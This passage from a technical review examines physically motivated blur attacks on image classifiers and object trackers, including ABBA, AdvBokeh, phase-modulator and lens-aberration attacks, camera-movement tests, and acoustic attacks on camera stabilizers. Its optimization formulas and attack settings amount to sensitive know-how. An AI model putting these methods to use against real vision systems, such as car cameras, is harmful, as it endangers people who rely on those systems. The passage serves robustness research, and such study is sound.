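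| Attack, made against Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on noise | HGD | Random resizing and padding | Feature-denoising ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel kernels | 68.0% | 63.1% | 65.0% | 81.0% |
| ABBA | 41.2% | 31.0% | 36.7% | 64.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 19.3% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 35.8% |
| Disk defocus blur, object only | 3.8% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 10.5% |
| MI-FGSM noise | 9.5% | 6.9% | 8.7% | 40.2% |
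| TI-DIM noise | 37.4% | 38.3% | 36.8% | 42.2% |

Inception-ResNet-v2 was tested with and without the noise training, which cut the success rate of MI-FGSM from 46.4% to 9.5%. ABBA's success rate rose from 29.7% to 41.2%, and Gaussian blur's barely changed. The defence against noise therefore gave no protection from blur here and may have made the model more vulnerable to ABBA.

The size of the increase depends on which images the rates count. Dong and colleagues define success as the defence's misclassification rate, so their figures include images that the model got wrong before the attack. The supplement repeats their figures for the first three defences. The noise-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 misclassified only 7.0% of images under the simplest noise attack, so it probably misclassified no more than about 7% without an attack. Those errors could then explain at most about 7 of the 11.5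 percentage points by which ABBA's success rate rose.

Errors that a model makes without any attack matter far more for the feature-denoising models. Guo and colleagues tested seven noise attacks on three such models, and all 21 success rates lie between 39% and 47%, although the same attacks range from 2% to 47% on the other defences. According to *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018), the ResNet-152 in the table classified only 65.3% of sharp ImageNet validation pictures correctly, and a version without the smoothing layers classified 62.3% correctly. Most of the noise attacks' "successes" on these models were therefore probably images that the models would have got wrong anyway.

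The blur rows cannot follow the same rule. Disk blur on the object alone has a success rate of 10.5% on a model that gets about 35% of sharp pictures wrong. If that rate counted every error, the blur would have had to correct about a quarter of all images, which is unlikely. These rows seem to leave out errors the model already made on the sharp pictures. If so, ABBA's lead over noise on the feature-denoising models is larger than the table suggests. Assuming the error on the contest images matches the validation error, TI-DIM fooled the ResNet-152 on only about 11% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly.

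In the supplement's table, background-only ABBA has a success rate of about 1% on the six defences outside the feature-denoising group, far below the rate for Gaussian blur on the same region, but 44% to 46% on the feature-denoising models. These figures are hard to believe under either rule and look like a mistake, so the table above omits that row.

Guo and colleagues tried to explain why ABBA transfers. For each attacked picture x′ and each of the four ordinary networks, they searched for a mask M that minimizes

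f(M · x′ + (1 − M) · x) + λ₁‖M‖₁ + λ₂TV(M),

where f is the network's score for the true class. The mask pastes part of the attacked picture into the original. The second term keeps that part small and the third, which adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, keeps it smooth. What remains is the region most responsible for the error. For ABBA the four networks' masks agreed more closely than for two noise attacks, and attacks with closer agreement also transferred better.

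Guo and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, supported by a correlation. Dong and colleagues found a related effect with noise. When they smoothed the gradient of the simplest noise attack with a 15-by-15 Gaussian kernel, its success rate against the noise-trained Inception-ResNet-v2 rose from 7.0% to 22.3%. Broad, smooth changes may transfer to defended models better than fine-grained ones. A simpler explanation is that blur removes detail that any model needs, and ABBA removes a lot of it.

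### Could a camera have taken these pictures?

The strongest evidence on plausibility comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues kept the two optimized translations but fixed every weight at 1/N. This is a uniform kernel, as constant-speed motion produces. Its success can be compared with that of ABBA with tunable weights:

| Weights | Inception-v3 (white-box) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
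|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 36.4% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Tunable | 65.3% | 31.1% | 30.0% |

So 29 of the 65 points against Inception-v3 depend on the freedom to choose weights. Without that freedom, the worst constant-speed motion the search found was hardly more harmful than Gaussian blur (34.7%).

Real movements change speed, so unequal weights are physically possible. But ABBA doesn't require neighbouring copies to have similar weights, so the attack may assign 40% of the exposure to the first position, almost none to the next six and 30% to the eighth. The object would have to rest, move quickly across the frame and rest again while the shutter was open, and the background could change speed at different times. Guo and colleagues justify the method by assuming that object and background move at a fixed speed during a short exposure, which corresponds to the uniform version. A tester could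 allow for changes of speed by capping the difference between neighbouring weights, which would give a perturbation set between those in the two rows.

The distance between copies is another problem. The preprint defines the translation limit as a fraction of the picture's width, so 0.4 allows a shift of 0.4 × 299, or about 120 pixels. Fifteen copies then lie 8 pixels apart, or 11 on a diagonal path. Guo and colleagues' released code uses a separately published spatial transformer, and such components commonly measure position from −1 at one edge of the picture to +1 at the other. If 0.4 refers to that scale, the shift is 60 pixels and the copies lie 4 pixels apart.

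Either spacing is too wide for a smooth smear. If a bright line one pixel wide moves 120 pixels at constant speed across a black background, it covers each pixel for 1/120 of a real exposure and leaves a trace of about 2 brightness levels out of 255, too faint to see. Averaging fifteen copies leaves 15 separate lines of 17 levels each, and turns an edge into a series of bands 8 pixels wide. Mahmud and colleagues saw the same fault when they averaged video frames of fast objects close to the lens. To keep copies no more than a pixel apart, ABBA would need about 120 of them, or a translation limit near 0.05. Guo and colleagues set N to 51 in one sweep of settings, which at the default limit would still leave gaps of more than 2 pixels.

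ABBA allows a shift of up to 120 pixels, which is 40% of the picture's width, whereas the 15-pixel smears in the bird experiment by Clarysse and colleagues covered 6%. The attack need not use the whole limit, and a large weight on the pixel's own position keeps the original visible under the smear, but a shift this long is still much more movement than slight camera shake.

ABBA also simplifies what happens at the edge of a moving object. A real object hides the background in front of it and uncovers the background behind it, but the published formula adds the shifted object and background layers together. If an object with brightness 0.6 moves across a still background of 0.5, the pixels at its leading edge receive 1.1 in some copies, and the pixels it has left receive 0. Both effects vanish only when object and background move together. An implementation can clip the bright rim and fill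 the dark gap, but the fill must be made up because the photograph doesn't show the background behind the object. A more basic concern is that the mask selects the most eye-catching thing in the picture, which may be a church or a sofa that cannot move relative to its surroundings.

BRISQUE, the naturalness score that Guo and colleagues used, cannot settle these questions. It compares a picture's local statistics with those of photographs that people have rated. It uses no information about the scene, so it cannot show whether any movement could have caused the blur. A smooth but impossible blur may score better than a real but grainy photograph.

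Human ratings would be better evidence. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) describe how to collect them for attacks that aren't limited by a pixel norm. They count a picture as adversarial only if the model classified the original correctly, people still give the altered version the same label, and their average rating of how modified it looks is within a set tolerance of the rating for originals. They didn't test blur, but they asked 346 people to rate images from six attacks that change colours or use image generators, and none of the six passed.

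Their standard would be demanding for ABBA because it compares images with the collection that the originals come from, where most pictures are sharp and a heavy smear stands out even if a camera made it. For blur, it would make sense to also ask raters whether they think a camera or an editing program produced the smear, and to mix in photographs with real motion blur.

### The NeurIPS reviewers' objections

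One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Guo and colleagues found the images natural and convincing. Another saw a clear difference between the adversarial images and real motion blur, and thought averaging video frames gave more realistic results. A third complained that ABBA's success rates were not strong and asked for a comparison with frame averaging. The most critical reviewer wrote that the blur often didn't look like real motion and seemed to cover the whole image rather than one object.

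Guo and colleagues replied that an attacker with a single still picture cannot know how the scene really moved, and that constant speed is common over a short time. They treated the uniform-kernel experiment as equivalent to averaging frames and stressed that ABBA succeeds much more often. This provides the requested comparison but makes the objection about realism harder to dismiss, because the extra success comes from weights that motion at constant speed would not produce. They could answer the objection that the blur covers everything by pointing to the separate translations for object and background. The separation seems to have only a modest effect anyway, since the whole-image variant has a success rate of 62.4%.

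The critical reviewer also doubted that blur made sense for an attacker, since people and programs notice it more easily than faint noise. After reading the replies, this reviewer added that a blur detector could reject heavily blurred pictures and ordinary deblurring could repair lightly blurred ones. The first reviewer disagreed, arguing that an attack is worth studying if it fools a system whose owners have not prepared for it. According to the meta-review of Guo and colleagues' paper, a long discussion ended without consensus, and the conference accepted the paper by majority.

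The objection about detection matters most for a deliberate attacker, who wants the picture to pass unnoticed. It matters less for accidental failures, where nobody is trying to hide the blur. In that case, a detector would also reject many harmless blurred photographs that the classifier would have got right, and how many depends on how often the camera moves. A phone app can ask its user to retake a rejected photograph, but a car has to work with the frame it has.

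## Defocus blur optimized through depth and lens parameters

A defocus attack needs depth information because a lens blurs each part of a scene according to its distance from the plane of focus. The disk blur that Guo and colleagues compared with ABBA ignored distance and used one disk size throughout the image. *AdvBokeh* (Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead altered the depth map from which a program renders bokeh, the photographers' term for a softly blurred background. The attack fooled a ResNet-50 on nearly every picture, but the depth changes were so small that they would barely have changed the blur from a real lens.

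### From lens settings to a blur radius

A simple thin lens focused at distance P spreads a point at distance D into a circle of confusion with radius

r = (A/2) · (f/D) · |D − P| / (P − f).

Here A is the diameter of the aperture, the opening that lets light through, f is the focal length, and r is the radius measured on the sensor. The formula comes from similar triangles. Light from the point fills the aperture and narrows to a tip behind the lens. If the tip lies in front of or behind the sensor, the sensor records a disk.

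For example, a 50 mm lens at f/1.8 has an aperture 50/1.8, or 27.8 mm, wide. When the lens is focused at 2 m, the sensor is 51.28 mm behind it, but light from an object at 4 m converges at 50.63 mm. The cone of light has a radius of 13.9 mm at the lens, so at the sensor, 0.65 mm past the cone's tip, it has spread into a disk with a radius of 13.9 × 0.65/50.63, or about 0.18 mm. If the sensor is 36 mm wide and software reduces the picture to 299 pixels across, the disk's radius is 1.5 pixels. In a full-size picture 6,000 pixels across, it is about 30 pixels, so reducing the picture hides most of the blur from the classifier.

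An attacker who controls the camera can vary the focus distance P and the aperture A:

| Setting of the 50 mm lens | Blur radius of an object at 4 m, in a 299-pixel picture |
|---|---|
| f/1.8, focused at 2 m | 1.5 pixels |
| f/8, focused at 2 m | 0.3 pixels |
| f/1.8, focused at 1 m | 4.6 pixels |
| f/1.8, focused at 4 m | 0 |
| f/1.8, focused at infinity | 1.4 pixels |

Focusing too near can do far more damage here than focusing too far. Background blur is also limited. With the lens focused at 2 m, even the horizon has a blur radius of only 3 pixels, the same as an object at 1 m, while an object at half a metre has a radius of almost 9 pixels.

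The depth D is a property of the scene, so an attacker can't change it without moving something. But software that adds blur afterwards, such as a phone's portrait mode, works from an assumed depth map, which an attacker may be able to edit. Editing the map gives the attacker much more freedom than choosing the focus and aperture, because the map has a separate value for every pixel. Focus and aperture are only two numbers for the whole picture, and a grid of 20 focus distances and 5 apertures covers them in 100 model runs.

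### How AdvBokeh works

AdvBokeh starts with a sharp picture x and a depth map m, which gives every pixel a depth between 0 and 1. A neural network R, trained beforehand, takes both and produces a picture with defocus blur. During the attack Huang and colleagues freeze the weights of R and change only the depth map, looking for the change d that solves

max over d of L(θ, R(x, m + d), y), with |d(q)| ≤ ε at every pixel q.

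The classifier receives only the rendered picture. Its gradient therefore has to pass back through the rendering network before it reaches the depth map. If g(p) is again the rate at which the loss rises when pixel p gets brighter, the slope for the depth at pixel q is

Σ g(p) · ∂R(p)/∂m(q), summed over all pixels p.

The second factor is how much the rendered picture changes when one depth value changes. The circle-of-confusion formula largely determines this for a real lens, but for a neural network it depends on the training.

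The plain version of the attack changes each depth value separately. A smoothed version makes neighbouring depths change together, and a third version changes only the background. The plain version can change each depth value by at most 0.0003. The other two have larger limits, up to 0.008.

ResNet-50 correctly classified 92.3% of 1,000 sharp images from the contest that also supplied ABBA's test pictures. Its accuracy fell to 86.4% with bokeh rendered from the unaltered depth map, and to 4.6% after the attack. Ordinary bokeh therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and the attack's search lowered it by another 82. After the attack, the network misclassified about 95% of the images it had classified correctly with ordinary bokeh.

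The attack also succeeded on most images against the other three networks, VGG, DenseNet and MobileNetV2. Images made to fool one network fooled the others much less often. If the attack worked by blurring away the details that identify an object, the other networks should have misclassified more of these images. The difference between the attacked pictures and the natural ones is harder to judge, because a caption and the main text of *AdvBokeh* are inconsistent about which images its similarity scores compare.

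### Could a depth change this small matter to a lens?

Suppose that the depth scale from 0 to 1 covers 10 m. The plain attack's limit of 0.0003 then moves an object by at most 3 mm. Beyond the plane of focus, the radius changes with distance at the rate

dr/dD = (A/2) · f · P / (D² · (P − f)),

which for the object at 4 m is about 0.0004 pixels per millimetre. The attack can therefore change its blur radius by about a thousandth of a pixel, from 1.479 to 1.480. Even at an edge between pure black and pure white, no pixel would change by more than about 0.06 of one brightness step out of 255, and rounding would usually remove the difference.

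The change is also small under other assumptions about the depth scale. If the scale covers 100 m, the change is 0.01 pixels. For an object only half a metre from the lens, it is 0.07 pixels. Many programs store inverse depth, which is larger for nearer objects. If the nearest object on that scale is 1 m away, the change is about 0.002 pixels.

The damage therefore probably comes from the rendering network's sensitivity to its depth input rather than from optics. This inference applies the formula to an assumed lens and scene, and it is strongest for the plain attack. At the largest limit, 0.008, an object moves 8 cm and its blur radius changes by 0.03 pixels. That could change a pixel on a black-and-white edge by 1.6 brightness steps, and noise of about that size can fool a classifier with no defences.

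Huang and colleagues found that the depth input made almost no difference to how closely the rendering network's pictures matched the reference pictures. The two PSNR scores were 24.78 and 24.81 decibels, less than 1% apart in mean squared error. The network can apparently use the picture alone to determine what to blur. If so, training did little to make it respond to small depth changes as a lens would, and an attacker can exploit whatever response it has.

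Phan, Mannan and Heide, in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, ran into a similar problem when attacking a different part of the camera, the chip that turns raw sensor data into a finished picture. The chip has no usable gradients, so they trained a network to imitate it and used that network to search for attacks. The network's pictures looked much like the chip's, but the attacks often failed on the chip itself. In one example, an attack meant to get a snowbird classified as "Shetland" worked on the imitation, but the classifier still labeled the real chip's picture a snowbird, with 48% confidence.

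Phan and colleagues then attacked the imitation, ran the attacked inputs through the real chip, and trained the imitation further on the results. With the improved imitation, their attack made the classifier label the real chip's picture "Shetland" with 89% confidence. Their experiments show that two renderers can produce similar pictures and still respond very differently to an optimized change. They don't prove that AdvBokeh would fail on a camera, because Phan and colleagues altered the scene or the raw data, not the lens.

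A direct test of AdvBokeh would put the attacked depth maps through an exact renderer, which computes each circle of confusion from the formula. If ResNet-50's accuracy stayed near 86.4%, the rendering network would be the cause of the drop seen in the original attack. If accuracy fell to around 4.6%, the attack would be optically possible. A tester should also repeat the search through the exact renderer, because the existing depth maps are tuned to the network and other depth changes within the same limit might work better. Putting random depth changes of the same size through the original network would show how easily it makes errors without any search.

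Suitable renderers now exist or nearly exist. *DiffPhysCam* (2025) describes a camera simulator that passes gradients through a physical camera model, with settings calibrated against real equipment. It also cites earlier work that used gradients to recover a camera's aperture and focus distance from images. An attack could use the same kind of search to raise the classifier's loss. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) is another candidate for lenses made of several glass elements, whose blur differs from a plain disk.

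### Attacks on focus and aperture

Published attacks that directly optimize focus distance, aperture or disk radius seem to be very rare, even in 2025 and 2026. The closest to a disk-radius attack is in *Blurring Fools the Network* (2020), where the attacker designs the Gaussian kernels that an image-processing system applies before classification. Many systems blur their inputs to suppress noise, so a bad choice of kernel could turn ordinary data into adversarial examples. According to the paper, the Gaussian form restricts the attacker so much that steering the classifier towards a chosen class is unlikely to work. A disk would restrict the attacker in the same way, since its only setting is the radius.

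Attacks that use real lenses have mostly pursued effects other than defocus blur. In *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) held an extra lens in front of a camera to mislead a model that estimates distance from a single image. The lens makes part of the scene look larger or smaller, and so nearer or farther. With a concave lens, the model's estimate differed from the attacker's target distance by about 11% on average.

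Defocus hinders the lens attack, because the extra lens leaves either the area seen through it or the area around it out of focus. According to *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the blur usually falls outside a concave lens and often inside a convex one, and it can shift the depth estimate away from the value the attacker intends. The attack therefore optimizes its settings to keep blur low. Most driving cameras have fixed focus, but a camera with autofocus may focus on either area and blur the other. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* includes the extra lens among its eight camera attacks, none of which searches for a harmful focus setting.

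Other attacks vary the zoom, as in *Adversarial Zoom Lens* (2022), or damage the glass. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) optimized small scratches on a lens or its cover so that headlights and bright reflections leave streaks, rather than defocus blur, across the picture. On driving scenes, the streaks made depth models place vehicles up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. An attacker can't adjust a scratch, or any other fault built into a lens, between frames. He and colleagues therefore had to find scratches that worked across a whole sequence, whereas AdvBokeh computes a new depth map for every picture.

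### Changing the light inside the lens

A lens produces a sharp point when the light waves passing through its different parts arrive in step. Delaying some of them spreads the point out. If φ(u) is the delay at position u in the aperture, expressed as an angle where 2π stands for one full wavelength, the point spread function is

k = |F(H)|², with H(u) = exp(iφ(u)) inside the aperture and 0 outside,

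where F is the Fourier transform. A squared magnitude can't be negative, and delaying light doesn't absorb any, so the weights add up to 1 after scaling. Every pattern of delays therefore produces a kernel that satisfies the first two rules for blur kernels, although nothing limits its length. Defocus is the pattern in which the delay grows with the square of the distance from the centre of the aperture.

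Kim, Kim and Song (2021), in *Light Lies*, optimized the whole pattern. They used a spatial light modulator, a computer-controlled panel that delays light by a different amount at each of its pixels. Their search minimizes

λ‖x′ − x‖₂ − L,

where x′ is the altered picture and λ sets how heavily visible change counts against the attack. It begins with a large λ and divides it by ten whenever 150 steps fail to produce a wrong answer. In simulation, on the same 1,000 contest images, the accuracies were:

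| Network | Unaltered | Random delays | Optimized delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.6% | 89.4% | 33.4% |
| VGG16 | 84.0% | 82.8% | 26.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 32.3% |

The random patterns changed the pictures about as much as the optimized ones, with an average PSNR of 33 decibels compared with 33 to 35 for the optimized patterns. Nearly all of the damage therefore came from the search. This result is much stronger evidence for an optical attack than AdvBokeh's, because the simulation computes the blur from the physics of the lens instead of learning it.

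The attack transferred poorly: pictures made against one network lowered the accuracy of the others by only 2 to 6 percentage points. This may be partly because the search stops as soon as the network misclassifies the picture. The result also weakens one argument about AdvBokeh, since a physically valid blur can evidently transfer poorly.

Kim and colleagues then built the system and photographed ten real objects, including a ruler, a syringe and a ping-pong ball, from a little over a metre away. ResNet-50 and VGG16 recognized all ten without the attack and none with it. The researchers also used the modulator to imitate three ordinary lens errors, matching each to the attack by structural similarity. These were defocus, astigmatism (blur that differs by direction) and spherical aberration (the rim and centre of a lens focusing at different distances). ResNet-50 still recognized all ten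 objects under every error, and VGG16 recognized nine.

So on these objects, ordinary defocus did almost no harm at a severity where optimized delays caused complete failure. But with only ten objects, a classifier that fails on a quarter of such pictures would still get all ten right about one time in eighteen. Kim and colleagues also chose the amount of defocus to match a similarity score and didn't search for the most harmful amount.

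The two kinds of pattern looked very different, and the optimized delays stayed within about 0.5 radians in either direction, while the ordinary lens errors reached 3. A likely reason is that how far light moves depends on how steep the pattern is. Defocus varies smoothly, so it needs large delays to move light a short way. A fine-grained pattern can move a little light a long way with small delays and leave most of the picture sharp.

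This attack requires control of a modulator in the light path. Microscopes and holographic systems may contain one, but ordinary cameras don't. The attacker may not need the classifier's gradients. *Black box phase-based adversarial attacks on image classifiers* (2025) describes a search that delays light in simple shapes and uses the network's output scores to decide which changes to keep. Its average success rate ranged from 32% to 63%, depending on the size, shape, number and strength of the shapes, and the method also worked in a physical setup.

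### Searching for the worst lens

Opticians describe lens errors with Zernike polynomials, a standard set of smooth shapes on a disk. One is a bowl, which corresponds to defocus, and another is a saddle, which corresponds to astigmatism. A pattern of delays is then a weighted sum,

φ(u) = Σ c(j) · Z(j, u),

where Z(j, u) is the j-th shape and c(j) its coefficient. A handful of coefficients replaces the modulator's 50,176 separate delays. The attacker loses the fine-grained patterns that made the attack by Kim and colleagues so effective, but what remains is the kind of blur that a badly made or misaligned lens could produce.

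*Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions* introduces an attack of this type, Adverse Lens Corruption, which uses gradient descent on the Zernike coefficients to find the worst lens blur. Benchmarks of lens errors instead test a fixed list. Because each coefficient has an optical meaning, an engineer can tell which lens error causes the classifier to fail. *Parameterized Adverse Lens Corruptions to Probe Model Robustness to Optical Tolerances* (Bäuerle, Müller and colleagues, 2026) connects such attacks to tolerances, the deviations from a lens's design that its manufacturer accepts. Tolerances would make a natural perturbation set, because the limit on each coefficient would come from manufacturing rather than from a judgement about how the picture looks.

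The results of such a search depend on whether the attacker may choose a new lens for each picture. Write L(c, x) for the loss on picture x taken through a lens with coefficients c. Then

max over c of E[L(c, x)] ≤ E[max over c of L(c, x)].

The left side uses the same lens for every picture, while the right side uses the worst lens for each one, which can be far more damaging, as in the earlier example of ten images under five blurs. A manufacturer deciding which lenses to reject needs the single-lens figure, because a camera with a fixed lens takes every photograph through that lens. The per-picture figure is more accurate for errors that change from shot to shot, such as focus errors in a camera with autofocus.

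## Blur tied to real motion: video frames, moved cameras and vibrating cameras

ABBA blurs images using made-up motion. Video frames capture real motion, at least roughly, and moving or shaking a camera can only produce physically possible blur. When researchers restricted the attack to such motion, they found that much of its success had depended on blur that no camera could produce. Few physical tests have been done so far, and their effects were either modest or not measured.

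### Following the motion in a video

Qing Guo, who had also led the work on ABBA, joined Cheng and colleagues in *Learning to Adversarially Blur Visual Object Tracking* (2021) to attack programs that follow one object through a video. These trackers receive the object's position in the first frame and draw a box around the object in every later frame. They score each position in a frame and take the highest-scoring one as the object's location.

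The attack treats two neighbouring frames as the start and end of one exposure and blurs the later frame in three steps:

1. It estimates the optical flow u(p), which is how far and in what direction each pixel p moved between the two frames.
2. It divides this movement into 16 shorter ones, where movement i covers a share s(i, p) of the total. This gives 17 instants, and the attack builds a picture for each by warping both frames towards that instant and averaging the results.
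3. It adds up the 17 pictures I(i) with weights w(i, p):

x′(p) = Σ w(i, p) · I(i, p), for i = 1 to 17.

At every pixel, the shares add up to 1, and so do the weights. For steady motion with the shutter open throughout, each share is 1/16 and each weight is 1/17. An object that moved 8 pixels between the frames then advances half a pixel per step, so its blur has none of the gaps that ABBA's long shifts leave.

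The flow fixes the path of every pixel, so the attack tunes only the shares and the weights. It finds the background position that the tracker scores highest, then searches for the blur that makes the tracker score that position higher than the object. This requires the tracker's gradients but not the object's true location.

The paths are more realistic than ABBA's, but the attacker has far more settings to tune. Shares and weights can differ from pixel to pixel, so there are at least 33 numbers per pixel, compared with ABBA's 34 for the whole picture.

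Guo, Cheng and colleagues built two versions of the attack. OP-ABA takes ten gradient steps on a frame and attacks only every fifth frame, because the search is slow. OS-ABA uses a previously trained network to predict the shares and weights in one pass, so it can blur every frame. The network's training penalizes weights that differ from 1/17, to keep the blur natural.

The next table shows attacks on the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++, a leading tracker at the time. Precision depends on how close the centre of the predicted box is to the true centre, and success depends on how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. VOT2018 uses a separate overlap score between 0 and 1 and restarts the tracker whenever it loses the object.

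| Benchmark and measure | No attack | OP-ABA | OS-ABA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100, precision | 87.8 | 46.1 | 55.3 |
| OTB100, success | 66.5 | 35.3 | 38.4 |
| VOT2018, expected average overlap | 0.415 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| UAV123 (drone footage), precision | 80.4 | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| UAV123, success | 61.1 | 38.0 | 41.2 |
| LaSOT, precision | 49.0 | 20.3 | 22.2 |
| LaSOT, success | 49.7 | 24.5 | 23.3 |

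OP-ABA usually does more damage, even though it alters only a fifth of the frames. The lighter MobileNetV2 version of the tracker lost more precision than the ResNet-50 version in nearly every comparison.

Without an attack, the tracker processes 70 frames per second. OP-ABA takes 662 milliseconds for each frame it blurs, which slows the whole system to 6.8 frames per second. OS-ABA takes 43 milliseconds and slows it to 17.6, still too slow for ordinary video at 30 frames per second. Both methods add blur digitally to video of real motion, so the attacker has to intercept frames between the camera and the tracker and replace them as they arrive.

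### Which freedom does the damage

Guo and colleagues also ran both attacks on OTB100 while holding one set of variables at its steady-motion values. The table shows the loss of precision in points.

| What the attacker tunes | OP-ABA | OS-ABA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary blur along the same paths) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Division of the motion only | 20.2 | 7.0 |
| Weights only | 34.4 | 29.5 |
| Both | 41.7 | 32.5 |

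Ordinary blur along the same paths hardly affects the tracker, so almost all the damage comes from tuning, and more from tuning the weights than from tuning how the motion is divided. An open shutter weights every instant equally, and the paper notes that realistic blur fixes the weights at 1/N. An object that speeds up or slows down changes the division of the motion instead. The second row is therefore the closest to something a camera could record, and the loss there is only 7 points for OS-ABA.

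Even the variant in that row allows physically impossible motion. Two neighbouring pixels on the same rigid car door may speed up at different moments, because none of the variants makes all the pixels of an object share one pattern of speed. For OP-ABA, the damage from physically possible motion is probably between 1.6 and 20.2 points.

The weights probably do so much because they let the attacker write noise into the frame, as ABBA's per-pixel version did. In OP-ABA each weight moves by 0.0002 per step for ten steps. If the weights start at 1/17, or about 0.059, and these steps apply to them directly, none can change by more than 0.002. Raising eight weights by that much and lowering eight others changes a pixel by at most

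8 × 0.002 = 0.016,

which is 4 of 255 brightness steps. That happens only where the first eight instants are white and the others black, as they can be at a moving edge. Four steps is also the standard noise budget for ImageNet. On this reckoning the attacked frame is an ordinary blurred frame with faint noise along its moving edges. The real changes may be larger, because Guo and colleagues saw some artefacts once they tuned the weights. Where nothing moves, the 17 instants are all the same and no choice of weights has any effect.

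On BRISQUE, a naturalness score where lower is more natural, the original frames average 20.2, OP-ABA 21.4 and OS-ABA 22.9, while two noise attacks on trackers score 24.8 and 33.6. But when Guo and colleagues looked at the pictures, they found the blur from OS-ABA more realistic than that from OP-ABA, the reverse of the BRISQUE order.

Frames blurred to attack the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++ did much less harm to other trackers. The MobileNetV2 version, which shares the same design, lost 2.5 points of precision under OP-ABA and 0.2 under OS-ABA. Three trackers of other designs lost between 6.6 and 12.3 points, more than they lost under the two noise attacks. Some of that loss may have been caused by blur of any kind, because the paper reports the effect of ordinary blur only for SiamRPN++. The tracker that lost 6.6 points lost 4.6 in a version that searches the whole frame again after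 losing its object.

### From a shift in the picture to a moved camera

In the physical version of ABBA, a moving camera produces the blur. To make this possible, Guo and colleagues used a uniform kernel and gave the object and background the same translation, since moving a camera moves everything in view. The search therefore covered only the direction and length of a single straight path.

That path is a shift in the picture, and someone has to turn it into a movement of the camera. For a simple camera with focal length f, measured in pixels, moving sideways by a distance T shifts an object at distance D by

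s = f · T / D, so T = s · D / f.

This is why the method needs a depth measurement and camera calibration. In a picture 299 pixels wide with f = 300 (a field of view of about 53 degrees), shifting a car 6 m away by 30 pixels requires the camera to move 30 × 6 / 300 = 0.6 m while the shutter is open. With an exposure of 1/30 second, that is 18 m/s, or 65 km/h, which is too fast for a camera moved by hand but possible for one on a moving vehicle.

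The formula also shows that the shared translation overestimates blur in the background. The same movement shifts a house 18 m away by only 10 pixels, less than the attack calculated. Turning the camera by about 6 degrees would shift everything by roughly 30 pixels at any distance, which is closer to the uniform shift the attack assumes and takes much less effort. Camera shake includes a lot of rotation, so an attack that searched over rotations would match it more closely.

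### The test in a simulator

Guo and colleagues tried the method in AirSim, a simulator that renders scenes and gives exact control over a virtual camera. In a neighbourhood with 70 cars, they picked views in which Inception-v3 classified the car correctly. For each view, they computed the blur, moved the virtual camera along the resulting path and averaged the pictures it took on the way. The table compares the success rates of the computed pictures and the moved-camera pictures.

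| Source of the blur | Inception-v3 (white-box) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from one picture | 97.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| Moved virtual camera | 85.3% | 9.7% | 14.6% | 11.0% |

The attack works almost as well with a real camera against the network it was made for, but it has little effect on the other three. The percentages fit 82 trials rather than 70, so some cars may have supplied more than one view. The three low figures would then represent 8, 12 and 9 pictures. Some of those may not be successes, because the views only had to be classified correctly by Inception-v3, and the other networks may have misclassified a few of the cars before anything moved.

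The 85.3% is surprisingly high. On the contest photographs, ABBA with a uniform kernel fooled Inception-v3 only 36.4% of the time, even with separate paths for object and background. The computed pictures also had a far higher success rate in AirSim than on photographs, where full ABBA reached 65.6%. Rendered cars are apparently easy to get misclassified. ImageNet has several classes for cars, and changing the prediction from "sports car" to "convertible" counts as a success.

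Guo and colleagues report no control test in AirSim that moves the virtual camera the same distance in a random direction, though it would have been easy to run. The low success rates on the other three networks are indirect evidence that the search mattered, since blur heavy enough to hide the car should have fooled them too. But Inception-v3 may simply have been weaker on these cars, in which case random movement would also have fooled it often.

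The paper's description of the procedure suggests that the computed pictures already had uniform weights and a single path. If so, the transfer must have collapsed because of some other difference between shifting a picture and moving a camera. That difference could be parallax, or it could be the border, since a shifted picture runs out of scene at one side while a moving camera sees more of the street. If artefacts of this kind fooled all four networks, the high transfer rates of the computed pictures are weak evidence about blur. If the computed pictures did use tunable weights, the loss of those weights is the obvious cause of the collapse.

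### The phone and the cup

Guo and colleagues also photographed a cup with a mobile phone, computed an adversarial blur for Inception-v3, and then moved the phone in the direction the attack had found while taking a longer exposure. Inception-v3 misclassified both the picture with the computed blur and the one blurred by moving the phone. The supplement shows four more such pairs.

The demonstration shows that a real smear can fool the network and can resemble a computed one. Without photographs of the phone moved in other directions, it doesn't show that the computed direction was more likely to fool the network than any other. Guo and colleagues also ignored the cup's depth and adjusted the length of the movement by hand, so the real photograph came partly from trial and error. If 20% of ordinary shakes of the right length fooled the network, someone who tried five would have a 67% chance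 of at least one success without any attack.

A stronger test would fix the path in advance, take each photograph several times, mix in equally long movements in random directions, and report every attempt. A robot arm, which Guo and colleagues suggest for later work, would make such a test straightforward.

### Sound that shakes the image

Many cameras have a stabilizer, which measures shake with an inertial sensor and shifts the lens or the image sensor to cancel it. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can blur a stationary camera's images without touching it, by using sound to control the inertial sensor's output. The stabilizer then corrects for movement that did not happen. The resulting blur caused object detectors, which find and label the objects in a scene, to make errors.

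Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, put the success rate of Poltergeist at nearly 100%, though that figure applies to the detectors of Poltergeist's time. Two lines of work took up the idea in 2026, one simulating the blur and testing it on newer models and the other shaking a real camera.

### Why a vibration leaves a double edge

Vibration produces a different kernel from the uniform one in most blur attacks. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, model the image as swinging back and forth along a line, so that its displacement at time t is

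x(t) = a · sin(ωt),

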